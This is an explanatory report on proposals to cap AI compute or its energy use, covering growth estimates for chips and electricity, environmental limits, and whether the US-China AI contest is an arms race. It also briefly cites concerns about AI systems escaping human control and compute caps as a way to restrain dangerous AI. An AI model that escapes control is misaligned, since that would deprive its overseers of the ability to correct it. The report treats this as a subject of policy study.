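# The AI Arms Race and the Case for Sufficiency-Based Limits on Compute

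## What do "arms race", "compute" and "sufficiency" mean in this debate?

Sufficiency-based limits on compute are ceilings on the computing power that societies devote to artificial intelligence (AI), or on the resulting electricity use and carbon emissions. Their proponents, mainly computer scientists and environmental researchers, broadly argue that companies and states are competing to build data centres, that the use of electricity, water and materials cannot keep rising at this pace, and that more efficient machines will not reduce it. They conclude that societies should decide how much computing is enough and stay within that limit. No single author makes the whole argument, and those who make parts of it have different concerns and do not always use the same word to mean the same thing.

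### Compute

"Compute" means the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, and the chips and data centres that supply it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes it as one of the technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers developed to draw images on screens and researchers began using for AI around 2010 to 2012. A company that wants to build a leading model now connects thousands of them in a data centre, a building full of servers with its own heavy power supply and cooling. The few firms that own the largest cloud data centres, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, are called hyperscalers. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often measure a stock of them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the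 same work.

A current AI model is a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input into an output. In training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The amount of arithmetic depends on the number of weights, the amount of data and how many times the data is run through the network. In *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race*, Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues (2026) put the training of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, at 30.84 million GPU-hours on more than 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They put the electricity for the GPUs alone at about 21.5 gigawatt-hours, or roughly 700 watts per chip, about what a small microwave oven draws.

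After training, the company runs many copies of the finished model to answer its users, which is called inference. A single answer uses almost no compute compared with a training run, but inference continues for as long as the service runs.

More compute has tended to give more capable models. Larger networks trained on more data do better across a broad range of tasks, and the improvement is predictable enough for developers to plan their spending around it. Better algorithms also get more out of the same chips, and some specialised systems do impressive work with far less compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes recent gains as coming increasingly from further training after the main run and from extra computation when the model is used. "Reasoning" models use this extra computation to write out intermediate steps before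 they answer, and longer chains of steps tend to give better answers. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues cite an estimate that a typical 80-token reply takes about 800 hidden tokens to produce.

In *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) base their case on the shift to reasoning models. Older models ran short of good human text to learn from, which limited growth. Reasoning models can generate and grade their own practice material, so they can keep improving with more computation, and the researchers see no point at which demand would level off. Their argument concerns technical returns, and it leaves open how much users will pay for an answer slightly better than one they already find good enough.

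### Efficiency, sufficiency and self-sufficiency

Heating a house shows how efficiency, sufficiency and self-sufficiency differ. An efficient boiler burns less gas for each degree of warmth. Sufficiency means setting the thermostat to a temperature that is enough, such as 19 degrees in the rooms people use, because 12 would be too cold and 25 is more than anyone needs. A country is self-sufficient in gas when it heats its homes from its own wells. A household with a more efficient boiler may turn the heating up and burn as much gas as before. A self-sufficient country may still waste gas, and a country that uses gas sparingly may still import all of it.

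In AI, efficiency means using less electricity or fewer chip-hours per answer. Sufficiency means that the total used for all answers and training runs stays at a level somebody has judged to be enough. A self-sufficient country would train and run its models on its own chips in its own data centres. This is the strongest form of AI sovereignty, a country's ability to run and govern the AI it depends on. Self-sufficiency can conflict with sufficiency, because twenty countries that each insist on their own data centres will probably build more of them than twenty countries that share.

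The academic source for the idea is Santarius, Bieser and colleagues (2022), in *Digital sufficiency*. They compare sufficiency with two older environmental strategies, efficiency ("doing more with less") and consistency, which means fitting production into natural cycles through recycling and renewable energy. They argue that both can fail to deliver savings because growth in output can outweigh any reduction per unit. They use "digital sufficiency" for any strategy, of four kinds, that aims at "directly or indirectly decreasing the absolute level of resource and energy demand" from digital technology.

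| Kind | What efficiency would ask for | What sufficiency asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Less energy and material per device or per unit of computing | Fewer devices, which last longer and are no more powerful than the task requires |
| Software | Less electricity and hardware use per unit of computing or data | Programs that keep total data traffic and hardware use low and still run on older machines |
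| User | An energy-efficient device | Fewer devices, sparing use of them, and use that helps people consume less elsewhere |
| Economic | More output per unit of energy and resources | Production that meets needs, with growth no longer the main goal; productivity gains go into shorter working hours |

Santarius and colleagues consider the hardware and software policies fairly easy to design and implement, but the user and economic ones politically harder. They published in May 2022, months before ChatGPT, and were thinking mostly of smartphones, video streaming and smart homes. *The Environmental Costs of Surveillance Capitalism* (2026) applies their scheme to social media, where spending less time online would count as user sufficiency. In *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026), Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues apply it to AI data centres, and ask when a smaller model is good enough and when software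 should stop using an AI model by default.

Santarius and colleagues define sufficiency as a reduction. Gujral and colleagues quote that definition but also describe sufficiency as having just enough, "rather than too little or too much", which is a level. For a rich country with many data centres, both definitions imply using less. But a country with hardly any may well need more compute than it has now to have enough, and a strategy of reduction would not help it. The level is also harder to establish. Joe Marsh Rossney and colleagues, who study the use of computing in models of the land surface, write in an abstract for a workshop on low-carbon computing that questions about efficiency have measurable answers, whereas how much is enough is a judgement, and the researchers who make it are swayed by how much compute they happen to have (Ezeani, Friday and colleagues (2026), *LOCO 2026 Lightning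 Talk Abstracts*).

### Arms race

Strictly, an arms race is a contest in which each side builds up mainly because the other does. Calling something an arms race in this sense implies that if one side stopped, the other would slow down. Arms-race framing is the habit of describing AI development as such a contest, whether or not it is one. A minister who says the country must win the AI race is using this framing, but the speech isn't evidence of why the country's companies are buying chips.

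Bakhtiarifard and colleagues, computer scientists in Copenhagen, use "arms race" more loosely. They describe the global AI arms race as a market-driven push in which "public and especially private actors" spend on an industrial scale to secure dominance, while others bear the environmental and financial costs. Their examples are a three-year, $52 billion plan by the Chinese company Alibaba, an $8 billion Chinese state fund and the European Union's €20 billion for AI "gigafactories". These figures show that many parties are spending heavily at once, but not that any of them is spending because of the others. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it has an ordinary commercial reason to build.

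The paper's title also makes an unexpected causal claim, that neglect of sustainability fuels the race. The reasoning borrows from Karl Marx, who held that a society's material base shapes its laws and ideas, which then protect the base. Here the base is chips, energy, capital, labour and knowledge, mostly controlled by a few corporations. That concentration shapes policy and research norms, which keep it in place. Excluded countries respond by calling for AI sovereignty, which the Copenhagen group says sometimes directly feeds the competition for compute. This plausibly explains why those countries would want to build compute capacity, but the paper does not test whether better carbon accounting or wider access would make anyone build less.

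The paper's more lasting contribution is to distinguish two dimensions, climate awareness and resource awareness. Climate awareness is recognizing AI's environmental impact. Resource awareness is paying attention to the economic and infrastructural barriers that keep people from taking part in AI development. The paper warns against confusing resource awareness with resource efficiency, which it counts as part of climate awareness.

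| | Low resource awareness | High resource awareness |
|---|---|---|
| **Low climate awareness** | State-of-the-art AI: very large models from a few firms | Inclusive AI: work on fairness, privacy and bias |
| **High climate awareness** | Green AI: compressed and energy-saving models | Sustainable AI, the goal |

Progress on one axis can mean losing ground on the other. Training methods that protect people's privacy add a good deal of computation. Data centres that run on renewable power are out of reach for many poorer countries, which are then held back by a lack of clean electricity as well as a lack of chips. These barriers show up in the group's count of papers at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading venue in the field. The group attributes about 2,305 of the 3,257 papers to institutions in high-income countries, 798 to upper-middle-income countries, 40 to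 lower-middle-income countries and one to low-income countries.

The group wants both a cap on the industry's total carbon emissions and a "Right to Sustainable Compute" that would widen access. Its recommendations range from having individual researchers account for resource use when they report a model's performance to setting global standards.

### The argument as five claims

Put together from its various authors, the case for limits runs as follows.

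1. Rivalry between states speeds up the growth of compute.
2. That growth is unsustainable.
3. Gains in efficiency will not contain it.
4. Societies therefore need a limit on the total.
5. A limit needs collective action, because a country that acts alone will fear falling behind, or will see the work move abroad (a problem known as leakage).

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues believe that there is an AI arms race and that global coordination is needed. They also think efficiency is not enough, but they propose limiting carbon rather than compute, and they would like more people to have compute.

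Wiesner and colleagues argue that efficiency cannot contain the energy use of reasoning models and that explicit limits are needed. These could be caps on energy for data centres, "compute budgets" for people and institutions, or taxes high enough to have the same effect. They mention rivalry only once, warning that companies and nations may put computational advantage before sustainability. Gujral and colleagues read the sustainability reporting of Google, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Meta and Equinix, which rents out data-centre space. All five companies acknowledged rising demand and treated it as compatible with sustainability, and none set a credible cap on it. Gujral and colleagues would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to build more. They trace the expansion to business models that depend on scale and market dominance, rather than to states.

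Whether a government can limit compute on its own depends partly on who is right about the cause. The three claims in the middle could all be true even if no state were racing another. In that case, a government that accepted them could cap its own data centres and would mainly have to worry about leakage. But if states build because other states build, a cap at home looks like conceding the race. Rivalry then makes a limit both more urgent and harder to obtain.

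Opponents can reject limits on compute for different reasons. Some researchers expect efficiency gains to outweigh growth in computing. David Patterson and colleagues, for example, predicted in 2022 that the carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink. A government might also accept every environmental claim and still refuse a limit because it considers leadership in AI worth the electricity.

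### Two reasons to limit compute

Some people want to limit compute because they fear what very capable AI could do, a concern that has little to do with electricity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers dangers including cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, and systems that escape anyone's control. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

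Regulating compute is a convenient way to address these dangers. Sastry and colleagues observe that data and algorithms are easy to copy, while chips are physical objects that regulators can count and withhold. They also note that a few firms dominate key steps in making chips and that a large cluster is hard to hide. The policies they examine, without endorsing any, include an international registry of chips and compute caps that work through physical limits on how chips connect to one another.

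A resource limit would need much of the same machinery, starting with a record of who owns how many chips, but it would measure something different. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues estimate that training Llama 3.1 in the United States emitted 8,930 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and that the same run would have emitted about 750 tonnes in Sweden and 14,737 in India. A carbon cap would treat these three runs very differently, even though each would produce the same model and so pose the same danger. Sastry and colleagues advise exempting small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing, whereas a resource limit would have to include the millions of ordinary queries, and arguably the manufacture of the chips.

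Limits on compute differ most sharply from ceilings on electricity in how progress in algorithms affects them. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 370 in three years, and at the fastest it would take three chips in two years. A threshold meant to catch dangerous models must therefore keep dropping, and if one consumer GPU were ever enough to train such a model, limits on compute would probably stop working. A ceiling on electricity can stay fixed even as each kilowatt-hour does more.

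The meaning of "enough" also depends on the kind of limit. Under a resource limit, it is a judgement about how much computing is worth the burden it places on everyone else, and a harmless chatbot uses up the allowance like anything else. Under a danger limit, it is a guess about the point at which a model could do catastrophic harm, and a developer could reasonably ask for an exemption by showing that its model is safe. Wiesner and colleagues' proposal to hold self-improving AI systems within fixed, verifiable energy or carbon budgets comes close to serving both purposes. Their reason is sustainability, but someone afraid of losing control of such systems could support the same rule.

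## How fast is AI compute growing, and what would make the growth unsustainable?

Chip companies do not consistently publish how many AI chips they sell, so researchers have to estimate the growth of compute. The fullest count is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, which estimates the sales of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei from revenue, chip prices, company statements and analysts' reports.

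### Measuring the growth

Epoch AI converts every chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. One million of Google's TPU v7 chips, each rated about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Real performance can differ from these rated speeds. Most of the 90% confidence intervals for its estimates span about a factor of two. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia numbers and least confident in its Amazon numbers.

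In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Its January figure, which Epoch AI also fitted to quarterly sales, was 3.3 times a year since 2022, with an interval of 2.7 to 4.1. A growth factor converts to a doubling time as follows:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln(yearly growth factor)

A factor of 2.5 gives 12 × 0.693 / 0.916, or about 9 months, and a factor of 3.3 gives about 7.

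Much of the drop from 3.3 to 2.5 probably comes from the choice of years rather than a slowdown during 2026. The January fit includes 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT, and the October fit starts after that surge. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, which did not yet appear in the company's reported sales.

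Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock of AI chips sold by the end of 2025 was roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The stock tripled in 2025, while new additions grew 2.7 times.

After a surge in sales, total compute capacity can grow faster than annual additions for a while, but the two growth rates converge. If capacity triples in a year from 1 unit to 3, and annual additions then grow 2.5-fold each year from that year's 2 units, the next year adds 5 units and takes capacity to 8, a 2.7-fold increase. The year after adds 12.5 units and takes it to 20.5, an increase of about 2.6-fold. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, about the rate expected from this arithmetic.

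People in this debate still cite a much faster growth rate, a doubling every 3.4 months. That figure comes from a 2018 OpenAI analysis of the compute used in the largest training runs since 2012, not of the world's supply of chips. At that rate, compute would grow about 1,500-fold in three years, compared with about 16-fold at 2.5 times a year. Even the compute used in the largest language model training runs has more recently grown only four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI.

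### Money

The International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) that the largest technology companies' capital spending passed $400 billion in 2025, and it expected a further 75% rise in 2026. That fits the 2026 guidance four hyperscalers have given investors, which totals $720–740 billion. Some of this money pays for buildings and ordinary cloud servers. According to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), five technology companies now spend more than the world invests in oil and natural gas production. Epoch AI, counting more companies, expected total AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product.

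Compute is growing because companies are spending more and chips are improving. Hyperscalers' spending has risen about 70% a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips has historically bought about 30% more computing each year. Together, these trends imply growth of about 2.2 times a year (1.7 × 1.3), near the lower end of the two to three times that Epoch AI expects. If spending stayed flat, the computing power added each year would still rise by about 30%, and the total stock would keep growing.

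### Electricity, water and materials

Data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh used worldwide, a total given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. The agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects that data centres will use 1,000 TWh in 2030 under governments' stated policies, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Their electricity use would then double in about five years, while the compute sold doubles in nine months.

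Better chips explain part of the difference. The chips that Epoch AI lists for the third quarter of 2024 add up to 1.3 million H100-equivalents, rated at about 1.06 gigawatts (GW) in total. A year later they add up to 3.9 million, rated at about 2.1 GW. The sums leave out Amazon's oldest chips, for which the table gives no wattage. Compute sold tripled, but the power needed to run it only doubled, because the average fell from about 810 watts per H100-equivalent to about 540. With the same improvement in chips, compute growth of 2.5 times a year would mean power growth of about 1.7 times.

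Computing capacity is also growing faster than power capacity at individual sites. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity in one AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while its *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an older study of a different set of machines, found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months and their power needs every twelve.

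The rest of the difference comes from the other work data centres do. The IEA expects AI-focused sites to triple their electricity use by 2030 and to account for about three quarters of the increase, which implies they used roughly 190 of the 485 TWh in 2025. Their use grew 50% that year, but most of the electricity went to websites, ordinary cloud services and company records, where use grew slowly.

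| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of AI chips sold per quarter, 2022–2025 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Compute of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Computing capacity of the largest AI data centre | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Power capacity of the largest AI data centre | 2.3 times | 10 months |
| Electricity used by AI-focused data centres, 2025 | 1.5 times | 21 months |
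| Electricity used by all data centres, 2025 | 1.17 times | 4.4 years |

Quoting one row instead of another as "the growth of AI" can change how fast the problem appears to grow by a factor of more than seven.

Figures for other resources are scarcer and older. The IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimated that data centres consume about 560 billion litres of water a year, including the water that power stations use to generate their electricity. It also estimated that by 2030 new data centres could need more than a tenth of today's supply of gallium, a metal used in power electronics. Greenpeace East Asia estimated in 2025 that making AI chips took just under 1 TWh of electricity in 2024, more than four times as much as the year before. That is only about 0.2% of the electricity that data centres use to run.

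### Could the growth physically continue?

"Unsustainable" can mean that something cannot continue or that it ought not to. Growth is physically unsustainable if builders run out of necessities such as power connections or chips, and financially unsustainable if it depends on money that investors will stop supplying. In both cases it eventually slows by itself. Growth is ecologically unsustainable if it pushes the climate, or a particular place, past a limit, and the market does not guarantee that such growth will stop.

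AI compute cannot physically keep growing at its recent pace for long. According to Ostrovsky's (2026) guide for Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI energy use*, AI computing drew tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026, and data centres' power requirements have been roughly doubling every year. At that rate, a sector drawing 30 GW would exceed the world's entire average electricity use, about 3,300 GW, in seven years.

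Shortages are already slowing the growth of AI compute. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the International Energy Agency's work, gives waiting times of two to three years for transformers, five for gas turbines and one to two for high-end memory. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips require, to last until at least the end of 2027. Planned data centres in Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas would need far more power than the local grids can now support, and the agency says not all of them will be built.

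These shortages are the main reason the IEA barely changed its 2030 forecast while investment boomed, but they delay growth more than they limit it. The agency thinks demand could be higher after 2030, once manufacturers have expanded, and some developers already bypass the grid by putting gas turbines on their own sites. Developers have proposed about 70 GW of on-site power but are building only 5.6 GW, so the proposals likely far overstate what will be built. Data center construction is still fast. The IEA tracks 93 large "AI factories" by satellite, and Tom's Hardware reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that their capacity is 17 GW, up from under 2 GW two years earlier.

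Ostrovsky expects the United States to find enough power, because electricity costs little compared with the chips it runs, and a company willing to pay for the chips will probably pay for the electricity. That seems right for any one company, but it is less clear that all of them could get enough power at once if they are queuing for the same turbines.

### Could investors go on paying?

The hyperscalers used to pay for their data centres out of operating cash flow. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake that cash flow in the third quarter. Beyond that point they have to borrow, sell shares or run down savings. The IEA draws the same conclusion for the sector as a whole and adds that the pace of building, and with it electricity use, will now depend on investor sentiment.

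Debt also spreads the risk to people who did not choose to invest in AI. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the Bank of England had warned of growing dangers to the financial system from AI borrowing, and that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in a customer that then spends the money on the maker's chips. The investment returns to the chip maker as revenue, so its sales look stronger than they would from outside demand alone.

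Demand from paying customers is real, though. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raised its annualised revenue from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The hourly rent for a graphics processor rose about 30% that year, whereas rents normally fall in a glut. Share prices are more mixed. According to Asianet Newsable, a fund that holds "neoclouds", smaller firms that rent out AI computing, had lost over 43% in 2026, while a broader data-centre fund had gained over 9%.

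Epoch AI makes a stronger argument that does not depend on a crash. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the world has, partly by taking a larger share of it. Once they have little more share to gain, quadrupling their compute every year would require global AI spending to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Only an economy that AI had sped up dramatically could afford that. Epoch AI concludes that the scaling of compute "is not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon". This is useful support for the claim that the growth is unsustainable, because Epoch AI is not making an environmental case. But it also weakens the case for a limit. If a lack of money would stop the growth anyway, a government might reasonably wait, although the gas plants that developers built in the meantime would remain.

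### Could the environment bear it?

Many people who follow AI's energy use closely think the environmental worry is out of proportion. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* collects estimates of 0.1 to 0.6 watt-hours for a typical text query. Ostrovsky calculates that an average American household would have to send over 400 chatbot messages a day to add 1% to its electricity use. AI uses a few percent of American electricity, compared with 12% for air conditioning, and data centres cause less than 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. The IEA expects data centre emissions to reach around 350 million tonnes in 2035, or about 2% of the power sector's total.

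These numbers are sound, and the more dramatic claims are inconsistent with them. Data centers are responsible for 2% of power-sector emissions. That share is too small to justify calling the build-out the "nail in the coffin" for the planet's life support, as Christopher Wright, a professor at the University of Sydney, does in the Common Dreams article *Driven by US and China, Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers*.

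Data centres produce a small share of emissions, but the *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects that their emissions will rise 70% by 2030, while total emissions need to fall. The scenario behind this projection leads to about 2.5°C of warming by 2100, as Down To Earth explains in *COP31*. The IEA's net-zero pathway, in which warming peaks at about 1.7°C, relies on cars, heating and industry switching to clean electricity. Data centres compete for that electricity. They accounted for about a twelfth of the growth in world electricity use in 2025, far more than their share of total use. If every sector must cut its emissions, the growth of data centres is unsustainable. If only total emissions matter, another sector could cut more to make room for them, and a defender of AI would say that this is worth the trouble.

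The fuel used to generate the electricity matters as much as the amount consumed. According to Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion*, by 2030 gas should supply about 60% of the electricity for American AI data centres and coal about half for Chinese ones, whereas renewables should supply nearly 70% for data centres in the European Union. These differences support the Copenhagen group's choice to cap carbon rather than chips, at least for climate purposes.

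Local limits are easier to test, and some data centres have already caused measurable harm. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant that aggravates lung disease, spiked in Memphis neighbourhoods near a data centre run by Elon Musk's xAI after the company installed gas turbines. Pollution controls or a different site would help the neighbours more than a cap on total compute. The evidence that data centres raise electricity prices is weaker. A market monitor blamed them for up to a quarter of the 76% rise in wholesale prices across the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states in early 2026, but the IEA does not yet see a clear relationship between data-centre growth and prices.

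The shortages will largely determine how long AI's share stays small. The IEA expects limits on grids and factories to hold the world to about 120 GW of new data-centre capacity by 2030, three quarters of it for AI. Ostrovsky notes that if the recent trend continued instead, AI data centres in the United States alone could need 100 GW by then, compared with the 120 GW that all of American industry averaged in 2025.

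## Is the AI contest between states an arms race?

Private companies buy most of the chips, but governments often describe the build-out as a contest between countries. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the White House's AI Action Plan, whose main goal is "dominance in this global race". An understanding between Washington and Beijing could slow the building if the contest is an arms race in the strict sense, but it would leave most of the reasons to build in place if companies are building for their customers.

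### The tests for an arms race

Definitions of an arms race usually include rival states, a military build-up, and a reaction by each side to the other. Defense One's *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots* (2015), for example, describes arms races as "interactive competitions between rival states" that build up weapons, capabilities or personnel over time. Michael Wallace's stricter 1979 definition required abnormally fast growth in military spending by two or more countries at once, caused by their rivalry rather than by domestic factors. The countries also had to have roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10%, sometimes 20 or 25%.

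Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applied Wallace's version to AI. He thought the United States and China arguably qualified as rivals, but that military spending on AI was far too small for an arms race. Bloomberg Government had identified $5 billion of AI research and development in the American defence budget for 2020, about 0.7% of a total of more than $700 billion. This share doesn't directly show whether spending grew fast enough to meet Wallace's test, but raising the growth of a $700 billion budget from 5% to 10% would have taken another $35 billion in a single year, seven times the AI figure.

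The figure is also six years old, and military interest has grown since. Arbel and Tokson report that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, recently ordered the integration of AI into various military systems on the grounds that "speed wins". Chatham House (2026), a British think tank, lists the growth of dual-use AI, which has both civilian and military uses, among the pressures pushing more countries to develop their own AI. These are signs of competition, but they do not amount to the kind of spending Wallace had in mind.

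Scharre also objects that AI is not a weapon. He compares it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which made countries richer and stronger in many ways. Counting private investment would make the contest look much larger, but most of that money does not go into arms. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* likewise describes the leading companies as driven by profit and not building weapons.

Because Wallace looked at whole military budgets, his test can miss a race in one kind of weapon that armies pay for by cutting others. Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission, according to Arbel and Tokson, and each has an obvious reason to match the other. *The Geopolitics of AI-Driven Arms Races* (2025) replaces the single "AI arms race" with several overlapping competitions, in fields such as cyber warfare, air warfare and nuclear deterrence.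 Some of these may fairly be called arms races, but a drone race explains very little of the demand for gigawatt data centres.

Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("The Dangerous Image of the 'AI Arms Race'"), prefer to call the contest a "geopolitical innovation race". They build on a criticism they credit to Asaro (2019), in *What is an 'Artificial Intelligence Arms Race' Anyway?*, that talk of an arms race treats states only as seekers of security in a purely competitive world. Their article summarises *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, a longer study, written with Daniel Lambach, of 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union. The governments hoped for shared gains as well as an edge over others, and wanted growth and status along with security. They relied on networks of companies and universities, and mostly described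 AI as a key technology for the whole economy.

The strategy papers the summary cites date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT, and they record what governments chose to say in public. Schmid and colleagues add that the US government and the American technology industry have moved closer together since 2025. Mixed motives also do not rule out an arms race. Germany built its navy before 1914 partly for prestige, and Scharre still counts the Anglo-German naval contest as a classic arms race.

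### The security dilemma

Scharre thinks "security dilemma" is the better name for the military competition in AI. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gave the standard definition in 1978, which is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. An arms race requires an abnormal build-up, but a security dilemma can arise at ordinary levels of spending and without hostile intent.

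Charles Glaser, another scholar of international relations, pointed out that making a rival less secure isn't bad in itself, since it may deter an attack. The harm comes from the rival's response. Both sides may pay for new weapons and end up with the same balance as before, or with a worse kind of war. Scharre's example is poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed it partly out of fear of French work on gas, and it added to both armies' suffering without giving either much advantage.

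With AI, he worries most about speed. If one army lets machines choose targets because they decide faster, its opponents may feel they have to do the same, even if the machines decide badly. Financial markets have had a similar problem, with high-speed trading programs contributing to sudden crashes. Regulators responded by requiring automatic trading halts, but states have no regulator to impose a pause.

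It is also hard for a rival to tell what a data centre is for, because the same building can serve a chatbot or a weapons laboratory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. Two governments looking at the same facts could each conclude that the other was ahead.

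### Richardson's model of action and reaction

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist, expressed this spiral in two equations. If x and y are two countries' stocks of arms, then

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the stocks change. The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's stock. The numbers a and b measure how much cost slows each country's buildup, an effect that grows with the country's own stock. The last terms, g and h, represent motives that would exist without a rival. If x and y are stocks of AI compute, g and h most naturally represent commercial demand.

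The stocks stop changing when both right-hand sides equal zero, that is, when ax = ky + g and by = lx + h. Solving these together gives

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

The countries will settle at this point if ab > kl. One extra unit of y eventually raises x by k/a, and that increase in turn raises y by kl/(ab). If kl/(ab) is less than one, each round of reactions is smaller than the one before and the stocks settle, whereas if it is more than one, each round is larger. The same condition follows from the larger of the system's two growth rates, ½[√((a − b)² + 4kl) − (a + b)], which is negative only when ab > kl.

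If the countries are identical, with a = b = 0.5 and g = h = 10, and both start from zero, the final level simplifies to g/(a − k).

| Reaction to the rival (k = l) | Stock after 5 years | Stock after 10 years | Final stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 32 | 43 | 50 |
| 0.45 | 44 | 79 | 200 |
| 0.6 | 65 | 172 | No limit |

With k = 0.3, each country ends up with 50 units, compared with 20 from commercial demand alone. A modest increase in k, to 0.45, quadruples the final stock to 200. Doubling g would double the final stock, but no fixed level of commercial demand can make a stable contest run away. Early on, it is also hard to tell a stable contest from a runaway one. After five years, the runaway stock is only about 50% larger than the stock that will settle at 200.

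The model is most useful where the two sides differ. One country's fear can lead it to build a lot, but a spiral requires both countries to react. If the United States reacts strongly (k = 0.6) and China does not react at all (l = 0), then kl is zero and the contest must settle, with 44 units on the American side and 20 on the Chinese. With k still at 0.6, the contest runs away only if l rises above about 0.42.

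In Richardson's model, a limit on one side would also stop the race. If one country in the runaway case capped itself at 50 units, the other would stop at 80, because the countries in the model only react. Neither tries to win, and neither would use a rival's restraint to get ahead.

The equations also leave out limits on money and electricity, and the possibility that one country's discoveries help the other. They hold g constant, although commercial demand for compute has been growing. Fast-growing demand could make compute grow quickly even with k = 0, so the growth rates in the previous section are not evidence of an arms race. How much of the spending comes from rivalry has to be measured separately.

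### The case that the race must be won

In the essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner made one of the most influential cases for racing. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to follow soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He argues that once AI systems do the research that improves AI, progress could accelerate sharply in an "intelligence explosion". Billions of automated scientists might then produce a century's worth of military inventions in less than ten years.

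Aschenbrenner's main historical comparison is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 or 30 years more advanced and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He expects it to overcome even nuclear deterrence, since the leading state could find an enemy's submarines, destroy its missile launchers with swarms of tiny drones and shoot down any remaining missiles.

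Aschenbrenner does not think the United States will keep its lead by default. He writes that China can make good enough chips and has built about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. It could also steal American algorithms, because the laboratories guard them poorly. He expects the Chinese government to make an all-out effort once it understands what AGI would mean for national power.

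He also makes a less familiar argument about safety. In a close race neither side could risk slowing down, but a country two years ahead could use some of its lead to make sure its systems were under control. He has little hope for a treaty, because either side could gain so much by breaking it.

This argument leads almost directly to opposing limits on compute. Aschenbrenner expects electricity to be the main constraint on the largest training clusters, and he imagines one cluster drawing 100 GW. The IEA expects the whole world to add 120 GW of data-centre capacity by 2030. Anyone who accepts his premises will think that capping electricity means losing the race. They will also reject Richardson's assumption that a rival slows down when its opponent does.

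### How decisive could a lead be?

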